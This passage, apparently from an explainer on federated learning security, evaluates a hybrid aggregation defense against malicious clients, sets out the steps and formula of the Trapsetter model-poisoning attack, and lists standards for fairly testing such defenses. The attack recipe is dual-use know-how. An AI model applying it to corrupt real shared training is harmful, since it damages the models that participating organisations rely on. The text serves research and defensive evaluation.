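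The experiments tested the hybrid with 30 clients, all taking part in every round, on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and motion data from 30 people carrying smartphones. Between 10 and 40 percent of the clients were malicious. Neither the hybrid nor any single rule performed best in every test, but the hybrid had the best average and avoided the collapses that each single rule suffered under some attack. Centered clipping did badly on its own under inner product manipulation and the relocated attack, yet the hybrid often chose it on the two image datasets, so a rule that fails over a whole training run can still be the best choice in many rounds.

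The labelled examples matter, because choosing a rule at random each round led to large losses under some attacks. Choosing with only 10 examples was sometimes worse than choosing at random, while increasing the number from 100 to 1,000 helped little. On CIFAR-10, the hybrid took 1.2 seconds to combine the updates, compared with 0.3 seconds for Krum.

Yue and colleagues then designed an attack on their own defense, called Trapsetter. In each round, the attacker does the following:

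1. It estimates the next global model by averaging the honest updates, or by training on its own data if it has only partial knowledge.
2. It tries a grid of nearby models, moving the estimate along the average honest update and along one random direction. It picks the model with the lowest accuracy on its own data and calls it the trap, $w_{\text{trap}}$.
3. It computes a malicious update that pulls the server's average towards the trap.

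If clients send the amount to subtract from the current model $w_t$, the malicious update is

$$g' = \zeta\,\frac{n}{m}\,(w_t - w_{\text{trap}}) - \frac{n-m}{m}\,\bar g ,$$

where $\bar g$ is the average honest update and $\zeta$ is a scaling factor. The second term cancels the honest updates. With $\zeta = 1$, a server that takes the plain mean therefore lands exactly on the trap.

With 30 percent malicious clients, Trapsetter left the hybrid's accuracy 8 to 10 points lower than other attacks did. The partial-knowledge version also beat the other attacks in most cases. So an attack designed for the hybrid reduced its accuracy further, even though the hybrid had withstood a collection of other attacks.

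It is less clear that the trap itself does the damage. With the experiments' setting of $\zeta = 0.001$ and 9 malicious clients out of 30, the formula as printed gives the trap a weight of 0.003 and the reversed honest update a weight of 2.33. This is almost the same as inner product manipulation with $\varepsilon = 2.33$, so much of the gain could come from a well-chosen multiplier. Trapsetter also does not simulate how the server chooses among its six rules. An attacker who did so might cause more damage, so the 8 to 10 points are a poor estimate of the worst case.

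### What a fair test requires

Many defense papers don't meet even this standard. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 50 papers from leading venues and identified six common flaws in how they test defenses. About 30 percent of the papers used only MNIST, and 40 percent used simplistic attacks. Testing only on MNIST can be very misleading, as the 2021 results for adaptive federated averaging showed.

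Testing a new aggregation rule requires an attack optimized against that rule by someone who knows every step of it except the server's random choices. The attack must cover the whole defense, including any filtering, clipping or validation before and after the rule. The adaptive attack on Divide-and-Conquer met much of this standard. If the optimized attack does no better than older ones, the search may have been too weak. Running the same search against a rule with a known weakness, such as Krum, would help exclude that possibility.

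The attacker should also try several perturbation directions and report the worst result, because a badly chosen direction can even improve the model, as happened with Krum on MNIST.

Testing on non-iid data is just as important, since Divide-and-Conquer did well on iid data but collapsed on FEMNIST when the attacker saw the honest updates. Results should cover a range of malicious client shares, from well below 1 percent to the maximum claimed for the rule, because results at 20 percent alone cannot represent both a keyboard app and a group of hospitals. Khan and colleagues themselves default to 20 percent to keep their results comparable with earlier work.

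Finally, a paper should report each rule's accuracy without an attack. It should also report the accuracy of both the best and the last model, because the best model's accuracy doesn't show whether accuracy collapsed later in training.
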